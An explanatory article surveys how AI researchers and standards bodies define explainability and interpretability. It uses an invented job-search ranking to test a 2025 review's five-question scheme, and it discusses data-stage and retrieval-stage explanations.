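# How researchers define explainability in AI: where, why, to whom, what and how explanations are given

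## What do researchers mean by explainability?

Explainability is, roughly, the property of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that lets people understand what the system does and why. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists it among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with safety, privacy and fairness. The research field of explainable AI (XAI) develops ways of providing it but has not agreed on a definition. Some researchers mean that a person can read the model itself. Others mean that the system gives its user an account of what it did, but they disagree about whether the account has to be true and whether the user has to understand it.

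Early AI systems often ran on rules that a person could read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 contributions to the field, traces the difficulty of explaining AI to later methods such as deep neural networks, which can have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its December 2019 search of the publication database Scopus showed that interest in techniques for explaining models had spread among researchers only since 2017.

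Many people encounter these models in interactive information systems, which are the search engines, recommenders, decision aids and chatbots they use to find, filter or judge information. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews user studies of tasks as varied as recommending films, investigating crimes and identifying edible mushrooms.

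Researchers often call such systems black boxes. A March 2025 draft of *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, distinguishes two kinds, closed boxes and opaque boxes. A closed box is a system from which an outsider can get only the outputs. An opaque box is a system whose criteria a person cannot work out even by looking inside, because people usually cannot read millions of parameters. A company can open a closed box by disclosing the model, but disclosure alone does not make an opaque box understandable.

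### One ranking, four people

An invented job-search site can illustrate the rest of the vocabulary. A model scores each vacancy using how well a jobseeker's skills match the advert, how far she would have to travel, how old the advert is and how often similar users clicked on it. The site lists the vacancies by score, with the highest on the first page. Engineers trained the model on records of past clicks and applications, and this training, rather than any engineer, determined how much distance counts relative to skills. Ana, a jobseeker, hears from a friend about a vacancy that suits her. She finds it well down the list and wants to know why it was not on the first page.

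Other people have different questions about the same ranking. The recruiter who posted the vacancy wants to know why so few candidates see it, and what to change in the advert. An engineer wonders whether the low score comes from a fault, such as a missing address that the software treats as a very long commute. An auditor wants to know whether the site shows well-paid jobs to men more readily than to equally qualified women.

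The *explanandum* is the thing someone wants explained. For Ana, it is where one vacancy ranked in one search, and for the auditor, it is a pattern across many thousands of searches. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), an earlier NIST report, covers explanations of a system's process (the design, data and workflow behind it) as well as its outputs, so a question about which click records the engineers used is also a request for an explanation.

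The *recipient* is the person or group who gets the explanation. A printout of the model's parameters might help the engineer a little but not help Ana at all.

A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as why this vacancy ranked where it did for Ana. A *global* explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, such as what tends to move vacancies up or down for everybody. A correct global explanation can be useless locally, because distance, for example, might matter little across the site but still be the reason this vacancy ranked low for Ana.

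If the scoring model is a large neural network, the engineers cannot explain a score just by inspecting the model. They can change the inputs slightly, see how the score changes, and infer which inputs mattered. This gives a *post-hoc* explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been built. People mostly use such methods on opaque models, but according to the ISO/IEC draft, they also work on readable ones.

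Two common forms of explanation give people different kinds of information. A *feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. In Ana's case, distance counted most against the job, the age of the advert counted slightly against it, and her skills counted somewhat in its favour. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have to differ for the output to change. For example, the job would have appeared on the first page if it had been in Ana's own town. That may be true but of little use to her, since she cannot change where the job is. In *GFGE*, a proposed framework for describing how explanation methods work, Zhong (2026) also points out that a change that alters a model's score is not necessarily one that a person can make.

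*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Suppose the site adds a chatbot, which tells Ana that the employer wanted more experience. This explanation is clear and plausible but unfaithful, because experience is not among the model's inputs, and Ana may spend a year trying to gain experience that the model doesn't consider.

Phillips and colleagues call much the same property explanation accuracy, and distinguish it from decision accuracy. The site may have been right to rank the vacancy low and still explain the ranking falsely, or it may have ranked the vacancy badly and explain exactly how it did so. Faithfulness also differs from clarity, since a full account of the scoring could be too long for Ana to follow, and a short one that she follows easily will leave something out.

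The ISO/IEC draft does not require an explanation to be faithful. Under the draft, an explanation can express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision but assumes nothing about what in fact affected it. If the site told Ana that the job is too far away, and distance would have been reason enough to rank it low, that would count as an explanation even if the model had ranked the job low because the advert was old.

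### An explanation, a property and a field

Researchers blur the distinctions between three terms. An *explanation* is information that someone receives to help them understand something about a system. *Explainability* is a system's capacity to be explained to someone. *Explainable AI (XAI)* is the research field that develops and studies ways of making AI systems understandable to people.

A system can give explanations without being explainable. The site could put the line "recommended for you because of your profile" under every advert. This is an explanation of a sort, and it would meet the first of Phillips and colleagues' four principles, which requires a system to supply some evidence or reasons but sets no standard for their quality. The other three principles cover whether the recipient understands the explanation, whether it is accurate, and whether the system stays within the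 limits of what it was designed for. But Ana would understand no more than before. The reverse is also possible. If the engineers replaced the neural network with ten short rules and never published them, the site would give no explanations, although anyone with access to the rules could work one out.

Some of the most influential definitions blur these terms. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of "explanation" and object that the audience determines which details help and whether they make anything clear. Their definition therefore begins "Given a certain audience" and describes explainability as "the details and reasons a model gives" so that this audience can easily understand how it works. Including the audience is an improvement, but details and reasons are what the audience receives. Read literally, the sentence defines an explanation and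 leaves the property of being explainable undefined.

The term XAI also varies in meaning, and can refer to a set of techniques, a type of system or a field of study. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote an earlier definition by David Gunning, in which XAI is "a suite of machine learning techniques" that helps people understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them. They find this incomplete because it leaves out other purposes, such as fairness and the search for causes. They instead define "an explainable Artificial Intelligence" as a system that produces details or reasons for its audience.

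International standards treat explainability as a property, but they have described it in two ways. According to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, a page by the telecoms company Orange, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) describes an explainable system as one that can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that humans can understand. The newer specification, which ISO/IEC published in September 2025, describes explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

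The 2025 definition replaces "humans" in general with a particular audience and widens "results" to behaviour. It also no longer requires the system to express anything, since a note accepts methods that let people interpret the system for themselves. Under the 2022 wording, it is doubtful whether the site with the ten unpublished rules is explainable, because it expresses no factors to anyone. Under the 2025 wording, it is explainable to the engineers, who can open the file, but not to Ana.

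NIST's 2023 guidance, which NIST is now revising, describes explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". This definition again treats explainability as a thing rather than a property, and it concerns mechanisms, whereas ISO/IEC's concerns factors or reasons. It doesn't mention an audience, but NIST also advises that descriptions should suit the user's role, knowledge and skill.

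### Interpretability

NIST can limit explainability to mechanisms because it uses a separate term, interpretability, for what a system's output means given the system's purpose. In NIST's summary, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why". ITI (2022), a policy paper from a technology trade association, instead adopts the ISO wording and takes explainability to answer "why". Ana's question is therefore about interpretability under NIST's definitions but about explainability under ITI's.

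In *How to explain AI systems to end users*, Laato, Tiainen and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners used up to 20 synonyms for XAI. The 2025 ISO/IEC specification notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, so it uses explainability as an umbrella term. Most of the confusion comes from the terms interpretability and explainability, and Zhong finds three broad positions on how they relate.

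The first position makes interpretability a prerequisite of explainability. A person must first be able to follow how the model works, and explanations of particular results then come by default. Zhong lists the computer scientists Zachary Lipton and Cynthia Rudin among the sources for this position. In 2018, Leilani Gilpin and colleagues argued the reverse, that explainable models are interpretable by default but an interpretable model may still fail to yield a valid explanation. The remaining position, common in surveys and applied work, is that the two words are interchangeable. Zhong cites Tim Miller's work on explanation in the social sciences and Christoph Molnar's textbook for this view.

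Lipton and Rudin disagree with Gilpin and colleagues over whether interpretability is enough for an explanation. At face value, both accounts make it necessary, so "prerequisite" is a slightly misleading word for what divides them. Suppose the site publishes its ten rules. If transparency is enough, Ana has her explanation. But she asked why this vacancy ranked below the ones on the first page, and she can't learn that from the rules until somebody applies them to her vacancy and its competitors. Zhong makes a similar observation that people can see a model's structure and still not know why it didn't produce a different outcome. On this point, Gilpin and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument.

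Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not fit any of the three views. Zhong groups them with researchers who use the words interchangeably, but they criticize this as "interchangeable misuse". For them, interpretability is a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, while explainability is active and covers whatever the model does to clarify its internal functions. They do not keep to this distinction consistently, since their glossary defines interpretability as "the ability to explain" or to give meaning in understandable terms. They also say that post-hoc techniques convert a non-interpretable model into an explainable one. If so, a model can be explainable without being interpretable, which both Gilpin and the prerequisite view rule out. If explainability requires a readable model, the site's neural network can never be explainable, however good the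 explanations Ana receives.

Zhong proposes using "interpretability" and "explainability" to describe things people do, rather than as labels for kinds of model. Zhong defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding" from something, whether an event, a model or another person's account. Explainability is "the capacity to construct and communicate an account" meant to make an event or outcome understandable, with reasons or causes included only where the evidence supports them.

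In the example, the engineer interprets the scores by studying them and forming a view of what counted against the vacancy. The site explains part of that view to Ana in two sentences. Ana then interprets those sentences, and may understand them differently from how the engineer intended. Interpretation happens both before and after explanation, so the question of which comes first matters much less.

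A drawback of Zhong's definition is that an account only has to be intended to make something understandable. A site whose captions confuse every user could still qualify, though it would not under the 2025 ISO/IEC wording. Zhong also acknowledges that "meaningful" depends on a person's task and background knowledge. The definitions are offered as working concepts, not measurement scales, and no user study supports them.

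### Five questions

Much of the disagreement so far comes from researchers starting with different questions. Gunning began with what XAI is for, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues with the audience, and NIST with the content of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues sort the words of definitions under five such questions: *where* in a system people need explainability, *why* anyone should provide it, *to whom*, *what* an explanation includes, and *how* the system conveys it. In Ana's case, the *where* is the scoring model, or perhaps only its output for one vacancy. The *why* might be her decision about whether to keep using the site, and the *whom* is Ana, not the engineer. The *what* could be the length of the commute. The *how* is what the explanation does with that fact, such as describing or revealing it, whether in a sentence or a chart.

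## How were the five dimensions identified, and how firm are they?

Zhang and colleagues identified the five questions by collecting sentences in which other researchers define explainability and related terms, counting the words, and sorting the common ones by question. They present the result as five dimensions "that researchers have used to conceptualize explainability". That claim is stronger than their method supports, but the scheme is still useful.

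### Finding the definitions

The definitions were one part of a larger review, which also covered how designers present explanations and how researchers measure them. Zhang and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard guideline for searching and selecting literature in a way others can check. They searched eight databases, including specialist ones for computing and psychology and general ones such as Web of Science and Google Scholar, and set no earliest publication date. The main search, in September 2023, found 1,391 papers. A smaller search in January 2024 added 100 more, using alternative keywords such as "interpretability", "scrutability" (roughly, a user's ability to check and correct a system's reasoning) and "generative AI".

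To qualify, a paper had to report a study with real users, contribute something about what users need or perceive, and show how explainability worked in the design of a system. It also had to be a full, peer-reviewed paper in English. Three researchers each coded a third of the papers and checked one another's work. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they agreed. One hundred articles remained, 17 of which reported more than one user study, so the review covers 121 studies.

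These rules suit a review of user studies, but they are an odd way to collect definitions. They exclude any paper that argues at length about what explainability means but tests nothing on users. The reviewers excluded a paper on human-robot interaction because it offered perspectives without an empirical study. People who run user studies may define the term only briefly, and several of the definitions in the review's appendix are quotations from earlier work. If ten papers quote the same sentence, its words may be counted ten times. The reviewers do not mention removing duplicates or say how many definitions they collected.

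The number of user studies is also not evidence for the five dimensions. The studies averaged about 95 participants, but the definitions came from the researchers' own writing, and the word counts did not include participants' views of explainability.

The search terms probably affected the vocabulary too. Every query in the appendix contains "user", and nearly all also contain "search" or "recommendation", so it is not very surprising that "user" is a leading word for the audience of an explanation and "recommendation" for its content.

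### Counting and sorting the words

Zhang and colleagues grouped the definitions by whether they defined explanation, explainability or XAI. They analysed the text of each group with Python and sorted the keywords under the five questions. The table shows the most common words and how often each occurred, but its totals include all the keywords in the review's full lists.

| Question | Explanation | Explainability | XAI |
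|---|---|---|---|
| Where | decision 10, model 7, system 4 | model 9, system 9, decision 6, AI 5 | AI 45, system 21, decision 13, model 13 |
| Why | understand 7, help 5 | understand 9, ability 7, interpretable 3 | understand 15, transparency 8, interpretable 5, trust 4 |
| To whom | user 7, human 3 | human 9, user 8 | user 13, human 8 |
| What | recommendation 10, reason 6, feature 5, item 4 | information 7, item 4, recommendation 4 | recommendation 6, specific 4 |
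| How | describe 3, present 3 | present 2 | reveal 2 |
| Total for all sorted words | 95 | 109 | 188 |

The evidence is very uneven. *Where* has 153 of the 392 occurrences, and *how* has 10.

"System", "model", "decision", "understand" and "user" appear in all three groups. The reviewers take this as a sign of a shared focus on how explanations relate to systems, users and decisions. They may be right, but researchers who write about software often use words like "system" and "user", whatever their topic. Showing that these words are characteristic of definitions of explainability would require comparing the definitions with other text from the same field. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017), an earlier word count across the conference proceedings of several AI communities, came closer to this. It looked at the words near each mention of explaining, interpreting or comprehending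 and kept only those with a frequency far above average, though it described its own search as "shallow".

### Explainability as a bridge

The review's main conclusion about the three terms is that explainability forms a bridge between explanation and XAI, based on the words their definitions share. Definitions of explanation are mostly about content, and only they include words such as "justification" and "alternative". Definitions of XAI are more about the technology and its goals, and only they include "black box", "transparency" and "trust". Explainability shares content words with explanation ("feature", "item" and "information") and words for context and goals with XAI ("AI", "interpretable" and "ML", for machine learning). The only word that explanation and XAI share but explainability lacks is "help".

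The totals fit this account fairly well. Words filed under *what* make up 48% of the list for explanation, 32% for explainability and 14% for XAI. Words filed under *where* show the opposite trend, at 22%, 29% and 53%. The 53% figure is probably inflated, because a definition that spells out the name of the field already contains "AI". But even with "AI" removed from all the lists, explainability still falls between the other two terms on both measures.

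The overlaps only partly support the claim that XAI contributes context and goals. Of the five words that only the explainability and XAI groups share, two ("output" and "prediction") don't fit the claim, because the reviewers classify them as content.

Many of the counts are also small. The lists include words that occur only twice, so adding or removing one sentence can change which groups appear to share a word. "Causality" is treated as distinctive of explanation, where it occurs twice, but an XAI definition in the appendix also contains it. The appendix's example of "causality" in a definition of explanation is about "causability", which means how efficiently, effectively and satisfyingly users understand an explanation.

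A more serious problem is that the groups are not separate. One definition in the explainability group begins "Explainability or Explainable AI (XAI) can be defined as", which defines both terms at once. Another, in the XAI group, defines "explainability in AI (XAI)". Researchers who treat the terms as synonyms will naturally define them in the same words. The overlap may therefore come partly from loose usage rather than from a concept that connects two others.

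Some overlap would be likely even if everyone used the terms carefully. If explainability is a system's capacity to be explained, its definition will probably mention what explanations contain, and if XAI is the field that tries to provide this capacity, its definition will mention the systems and the goals. The word counts are consistent with this relationship but only weakly test it.

### What the counts lose

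A word count ignores how words relate to each other. One definition of explainability in the appendix is "the ability of a model to make its functioning clearer to an audience". Another includes "the ability of humans to understand the explanation". The ability belongs to the model in the first and to people in the second, which is a real disagreement about what explainability is, but the count records both only as occurrences of "ability".

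Zhang and colleagues classify "ability" as a goal, under *why*, where it is the second most common word for explainability. But an ability isn't a goal. The word describes what kind of thing explainability is, which none of the five questions covers, even though published definitions disagree about it.

"Decision" is also hard to place. The reviewers file it under *where* but file "prediction" and "recommendation" under *what*, though all three can name a system's output. When the job-search site put Ana's vacancy far down the list, it predicted how well the job would suit her, decided where to rank it and, in effect, recommended other jobs instead. A definition that mentions the system's decisions would count towards *where*, and one that mentions its recommendations towards *what*, even if both authors had the same ranking in mind.

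Some definitions refer to users' decisions rather than the system's. The appendix's example for explanation concerns helping users "to make a better decision", which is a purpose and would fit better under *why*. Moving "decision" to *what* in all three lists would leave explainability in the middle, so the bridging claim doesn't depend on this choice, but the category sizes would change. For explanation, *where* would lose almost half of its 21 occurrences.

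Other entries are plain misreadings. "Technology" is listed among the content words for XAI, but the appendix's example is a definition that calls for explaining decisions in "non-technical terms", which is advice about wording and almost the opposite of technical content. "Accuracy" is listed among the goals of XAI, but in the example it is a constraint, since the model should stay accurate while becoming more transparent. Researchers often worry that a more understandable model will be less accurate.

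The problems are greatest under *how*, which had the fewest words to begin with. The only *how* word for explainability is "present", which occurs twice. Two definitions of explainability in the appendix contain it, and in both the system presents search results or a recommendation to the user, not an explanation. The example for explanation uses "present" as an adjective, in discussing which features "are present" in a medical image. The only *how* word for XAI is "reveal", and its example is the definition of "explainability in AI (XAI)" mentioned above. "Describe" fits *how* better, because its example is about an explanation that describes why one event occurred and not another.

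The reviewers also change what *how* means. In their methods section, it covers "the actions or effects that the explanation has on the user". Helping someone understand is then a *how*, which makes *how* difficult to separate from *why*. In their discussion, *how* is the way a system conveys explainability, through actions such as opening up a hidden process or depicting an output. They explicitly distinguish this from the choice between, for instance, text and a chart. But when they advise designers to use the five questions, they connect *how* with "delivery strategy", which seems to include that choice.

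Their sorting left out some words. "Answer" occurs twice in definitions of explanation, including one that describes a narrative answering the question of why something happened. It appears in the full list of frequencies but under none of the five questions. Putting it under *how* would have added the idea that an explanation responds to somebody's question, which "describe", "reveal" and "present" do not convey.

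### Whose questions are they?

Zhang and colleagues chose the five questions (where, why, to whom, what and how) themselves and sorted wording from the studies' definitions of explainability under them. The studies had not used these questions to define explainability. The researchers defined each category in their codebooks for study characteristics, interface designs and measures, but gave only a short phrase for each of the five questions. They do not report trying a different set of questions or having a second person sort the wording independently.

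The fact that the question words fit is also not strong evidence for the scheme, because they are general enough to fit most things that one person does for another. Someone could sort definitions of road signs the same way, with junctions under *where*, safety under *why*, drivers under *to whom*, directions under *what* and pointing under *how*. That would be a reasonable way to organize a discussion, but it would not show that the concept of a road sign has five parts.

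Other researchers have divided the subject differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already organized a discussion under "What, Why, What For and How". *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, identifies three components in its own definition: insights, a targeted audience and a need. These correspond roughly to *what*, *to whom* and *why*, which are also the questions with the clearest evidence in the 2025 review, because all three groups contain plenty of words and few of those words would fit elsewhere. *Where* is less secure because it overlaps with *what*, and *how* has hardly any support in the counts.

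The material is also getting old. Zhang and colleagues posted the review in July 2025, about 17 months after they finished searching for papers. They acknowledge that they may have missed recent work, particularly on systems built on large language models, which power most current chatbots. Only four of the interactive interfaces they reviewed were chatbots.

Researchers now discuss several kinds of explanation that the keyword lists barely reflect. *From Features to Actions* (2026) covers logs of the actions a model took during a task, and provenance, which connects an answer to the outside sources the system retrieved for it. The word "provenance" is not in the lists, though one older definition in the review's appendix mentions "provenance for facts". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out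 its reasoning step by step, as a contested form of explanation, because people may trust reasoning that sounds plausible even when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

*Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) raises the more basic objection that researchers still treat an explanation as an artifact for a system to show a user. It argues that the user and the system should construct the explanation together in conversation, and that timing, tone and the repair of misunderstandings affect how people interpret it. The verbs "describe", "reveal" and "present" all suggest that the system has a finished explanation to hand over.

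The five questions are still usable. For example, a log of actions can go under *what*, and a conversation under *how*. But the counts come from what one group of researchers wrote up to early 2024, so a word missing from them may be common in definitions now.

### A checklist

The scheme works better as a checklist for reading definitions, a use that does not depend on the counts. Zhang and colleagues use it this way when they point out, for example, that definitions rarely cover the preparation of training data. They also recommend that researchers answer the five questions before designing an explanation or choosing how to evaluate it. A team that defines explainability as a way to build trust would then have to measure trust. This advice is sensible, but the review does not test whether following it leads to better studies.

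The checklist can reveal gaps in standards bodies' definitions. Both ISO/IEC wordings mention a system, an audience, understanding, and some content (factors or reasons), but only the 2022 wording covers *how*, through the verb "express". NIST's definition covers *where* and *what* but not *why* or *to whom*. Anyone can check a definition this way in a minute or two and see what it leaves the reader to assume.

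A definition can specify all five dimensions without requiring the explanation to be true. Under such a definition, the chatbot's clear but false statement to Ana that the employer wanted more experience could count as an explanation. Two definitions in the review's appendix do require accuracy. One describes an explanation as an interface that "accurately approximates the model", and the other requires "an accurate description of a decision-maker". The keyword lists include neither requirement. They list "accuracy" only for XAI, with an example about the model's performance.

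## Where in a system is explainability needed?

Researchers use "where" in at least three senses. It can mean the thing being explained, such as a model, a whole system or one decision. It can mean a stage in the system's life, such as data collection, training, output or everyday use. It can also mean the setting in which people use the system, such as medicine, hiring or leisure.

Zhang and colleagues use *where* in more than one of these senses. The words they filed under it mostly name objects ("model", "system", "decision"), but their examples in advice to designers are data preparation, the presentation of outputs and decision support, which are closer to stages. They recorded settings separately, as application domains.

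The stage, the object and the setting of an explanation can each change without the others. On the job-search site, an engineer can examine the scoring model before launch or after a year of use, which changes only the stage. After that year, Ana may ask about one ranking while an auditor asks about the whole model, which changes only the object. A music service could use much the same kind of model to rank songs, which changes the setting. Some combinations are impossible, since nobody can explain an output before there is a model to produce it. But a definition that mentions only "the model" doesn't specify the stage or the setting.

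Even within a single setting, researchers disagree about whether explainability is needed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews 34 publications on whether AI in clinics has to be explainable, and finds no consensus and no trend over time. For example, the ethicist Alex John London values accuracy above explainability and argues that only this approach fits the goals of evidence-based medicine, while the philosopher Luciano Floridi considers explainability necessary.

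### The neglected data stage

Zhang and colleagues found that definitions mostly cover models and systems and rarely cover data preparation, including what data the developers used for training. Neither "data" nor "training" is among the keywords they sorted. The counts are so small that the absence of these words is weak evidence, but other researchers have noticed the same gap. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) compared 13 earlier surveys of XAI and judged that only four covered the explanation of data.

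Zhang and colleagues took their list of stages from *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which calls data preparation "a key explanandum" (something to be explained) of a machine learning model. Developers of a self-driving car, for instance, may need to show that their training data covers every type of road junction in the country where the car will drive.

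Suppose most of the clicks in the job-search site's training data came from people in large cities, who had plenty of vacancies nearby and rarely clicked on distant ones. The model would learn to rank distant vacancies much lower. Ana lives in the countryside and expects to drive 40 minutes to work, but the site ranks her vacancy as if she lived in a city. A feature attribution would correctly show that distance counted most against the vacancy, and a counterfactual explanation would correctly show that a nearer job would have ranked higher. A printout of the whole model might show how much distance counts. But none of these would show that distance counts so much because most of the clicks came from people in cities.

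An auditor could compare rural and urban users and notice that rural users seldom apply for the jobs on their first page. That would suggest a problem, but the cause could also be a software fault or a shortage of suitable rural jobs. Someone has to look at the click records to find out. The records would also help engineers choose a repair. Engineers who looked only at the model might make distance count less for everybody, which could worsen the rankings for city users. If they knew about the clicks, they could collect more from rural users instead.

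Some researchers try to trace outputs back to the data using *training data attribution*. They estimate how much particular training examples influenced an output, for instance by asking how it would differ if engineers had trained the model without those examples. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews in which end users did not know what data their systems were trained on and had not come across this kind of explanation. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), a study of what AI practitioners need, identifies model developers as the main audience and debugging as the main use.

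According to the 2024 study, a method based on removing examples is best suited to problems that people can fix by deleting data. The job-search model has the opposite problem, because the clicks it needs were never in the records. Attribution could show that city users' clicks drove the ranking, but an engineer would still have to notice which users were missing from the records.

A summary of the whole training set would probably be more useful here. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) describes a dashboard that explains both the training data and the model, on the grounds that people learn more from the two together.

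### Explaining the whole workflow

Paterakis and colleagues propose Holistic Explainable AI (HXAI), which provides explanations at every stage of building a model. It covers the data, analysis set-up, learning process and results. An AI agent then combines the explanations and discusses them with the user.

Methods proposed for the data stage include charts, summaries (including separate ones for subgroups), analyses of how variables relate to each other, and checks for missing values, errors, bias, wrong labels and duplicates. On the job-search site, counting clicks by region might be enough to expose the problem.

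The analysis set-up covers what people decide before training begins, including what the model should predict and how they will test it. In one of the paper's examples, the system would explain to a user analysing breast cancer data that the model has to predict whether a patient has cancer, and why the chosen measure of success suits a task where finding the real cases is so important. If the dataset were small, it would also explain why a single test would be unreliable. On the job-search site, the engineers chose to learn from clicks and applications rather than, say, from who got the job. Ana might trust the ranking less if she knew this, since people click on adverts for all sorts of reasons.

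Explanations of the learning process show how training went, including which settings the software tried and how performance changed. These would probably help Ana least. Paterakis and colleagues cite a study of 36 people who used software that builds models automatically. Only the machine learning experts in the study benefited from this information.

Results include the model's outputs, which HXAI explains with standard XAI methods, and the model's quality, meaning its accuracy, its fairness and the kinds of cases it gets wrong. An error analysis might show that the job-search rankings are worse for rural users, and the agent could connect this with the number of clicks by region. Neither finding would explain much alone, and failures like this, whose cause is hard to see from one stage, are the best argument for looking at several stages together.

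There is little evidence yet that all this would help people. Paterakis and colleagues wrote a bank of 112 questions that users might ask and found important gaps when they checked existing tools against it, but those gaps don't prove that users would benefit from filling them. They cite an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which 17 non-experts understood a recommender better when they understood the whole process behind its predictions. Other studies they cite found that longer explanations made users less satisfied and that very detailed ones could reduce trust. Three of the five authors work for JADBio, a company whose software automates this kind of analysis, so they have some commercial interest in the idea.

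### Search and ranking

A search engine or recommender also runs in stages. The job-search example has so far been simplified to one model that scores every vacancy. According to *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025), large search systems almost always retrieve first and rerank afterwards. A fast but less precise method selects a small set of candidates, then a slower, more powerful model puts them in order. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes a further step in commercial recommenders that adjusts the order for business aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

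*Towards a Relevance Posterior in Neural Information Access* (2026) explains that the early stages typically measure only how well the words or meanings match, while later ones can also use the user's history and the document's quality.

Suppose the job-search site adopts all these stages. A vacancy for a "bookkeeper" might never reach the scoring model because Ana typed "accounts assistant", so there would be no score to explain. Another vacancy might score well but end up on the third page because the site moved paying employers' vacancies above it. Even a faithful explanation of its score would then mislead Ana about why it ranked low.

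Some researchers have begun to explain individual stages. *Towards Explaining Query Expansion Performance in Information Retrieval* (Saha, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) examines query expansion, in which a system adds related words to a search, such as "bookkeeper" to "accounts assistant". This improves results on average but makes some searches worse. The researchers used documents already known to be relevant to build a near-ideal version of each query, then compared real expansions with it. Expansions closer to the ideal tended to give better results, and the comparison can show which useful words a method missed. They intend these explanations for researchers and developers. A live site usually couldn't offer them to Ana because it doesn't know in advance which vacancies are relevant to her.

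*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains the retrieval stage of systems that convert queries and documents into lists of numbers and look for close matches. The method breaks these numbers down into features, uses a language model to describe each feature in words, and lists the features that a query and a document share. For a question about Marx's account of profit, one shared feature was "Surplus value and capitalist profit". To test whether the shared features mattered, the researchers erased them from the document's numbers. This weakened the match on all seven datasets, and the average drop was larger than with an earlier method.

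Ana, however, wants to know why a vacancy was *not* near the top. In *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, Chandna and Sen (2024) observe that earlier work mostly explained why documents were relevant and paid little attention to why one missed the top results. Their method looks for words that would improve a document's ranking if added. That would be more useful to the recruiter, who can edit the advert, than to Ana.

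A result may be missing because of the data or the processing. In database research, *To not miss the forest for the trees* (Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explanations that trace a missing result to missing input data from those that trace it to a particular step of the query. The bookkeeping job might be absent because the employer never posted it or because a filter removed it, and Ana can do something about the filter.

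Chatbots raise similar problems when they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents for a language model to use in writing an answer. In February 2025, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) found no research dedicated to explaining retrieval in these systems. Researchers have since started to study this. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts errors by the component that causes them, including steps before the model starts writing, which earlier lists had often overlooked. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) explains the retriever and the language model separately and measures the mismatch between them, but leaves rerankers to future work.

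It can be hard to tell which stage of a system failed. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong answers from an AI agent that had not retrieved a passage it needed. Either the retriever could not have found the passage, or the agent never made a search that would have found it. The log looks the same in both cases. To separate them, the researchers kept the retriever and documents fixed and gave the agent a checklist of questions it still had to answer. If the agent then found the passage, the retriever must have been able to reach it all along; if not, the test was inconclusive. With the checklist, wrong answers attributed to missing evidence on 1,000 questions fell from 382 to 234 with one retriever and from 383 to 274 with another.

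Part of that fall may come from how the researchers classified the errors. If the agent ticked off a question too early, they counted a reasoning error even when a passage was missing, and the agent without a checklist could not make this error. The total number of wrong answers barely changed, falling from 551 to 533 and from 577 to 572. But the recovered passages show that even a complete log may not reveal where a system went wrong, and that researchers may have to change something and run the system again to find out.

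### The case for a narrower definition

If explainability covers everything from data collection to the final ranking, it may become hard to distinguish from good record-keeping. Developers already write datasheets, which document how they collected a dataset, and model cards, which describe a trained model's uses, performance and ethical issues. Paterakis and colleagues acknowledge that model cards partly inspired their explanations of the analysis set-up, but say their data summaries go further than datasheets by analysing the data itself. Under a wide enough definition, a company could publish all these documents and call its system explainable without knowing why its model ranked one vacancy low.

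A narrower definition avoids this. *"Just" accuracy?*, a 2022 paper on allocating medical resources, treats explainability as a matter of how and why an algorithm produced a particular output. Even Paterakis and colleagues define XAI as research on explaining a model's predictions, and use their new term for the rest.

McDermid and colleagues also separate the two, although they consider data preparation important. In their view, XAI methods can describe how a model reached a prediction but cannot justify it. A justification has to refer to choices that people made during development and are answerable for. XAI methods are therefore only one part of a wider system of accountability.

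Another argument for the narrow view is that researchers can test an explanation of an output by changing the inputs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. To check an engineer's account of why she chose a dataset, they would instead have to consult records or ask her colleagues.

But a narrow definition would exclude the city users' clicks, which are the reason distance counts so heavily against Ana's vacancy. The 2025 ISO/IEC wording, which refers to the reasons for a system's behaviour, seems to include them. A sensible compromise would be to include facts about earlier stages when they help explain something the system does. The clicks would qualify if retraining the model on a more balanced set made distance count for less. The name of the company that stored the click records would not qualify, although it might well belong in the datasheet.

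## Why are explanations given?

Definitions most often give understanding as the reason for explaining something. In Zhang and colleagues' counts, "understand" accounts for 31 of the 74 occurrences under *why*, far more than "transparency" or "trust".

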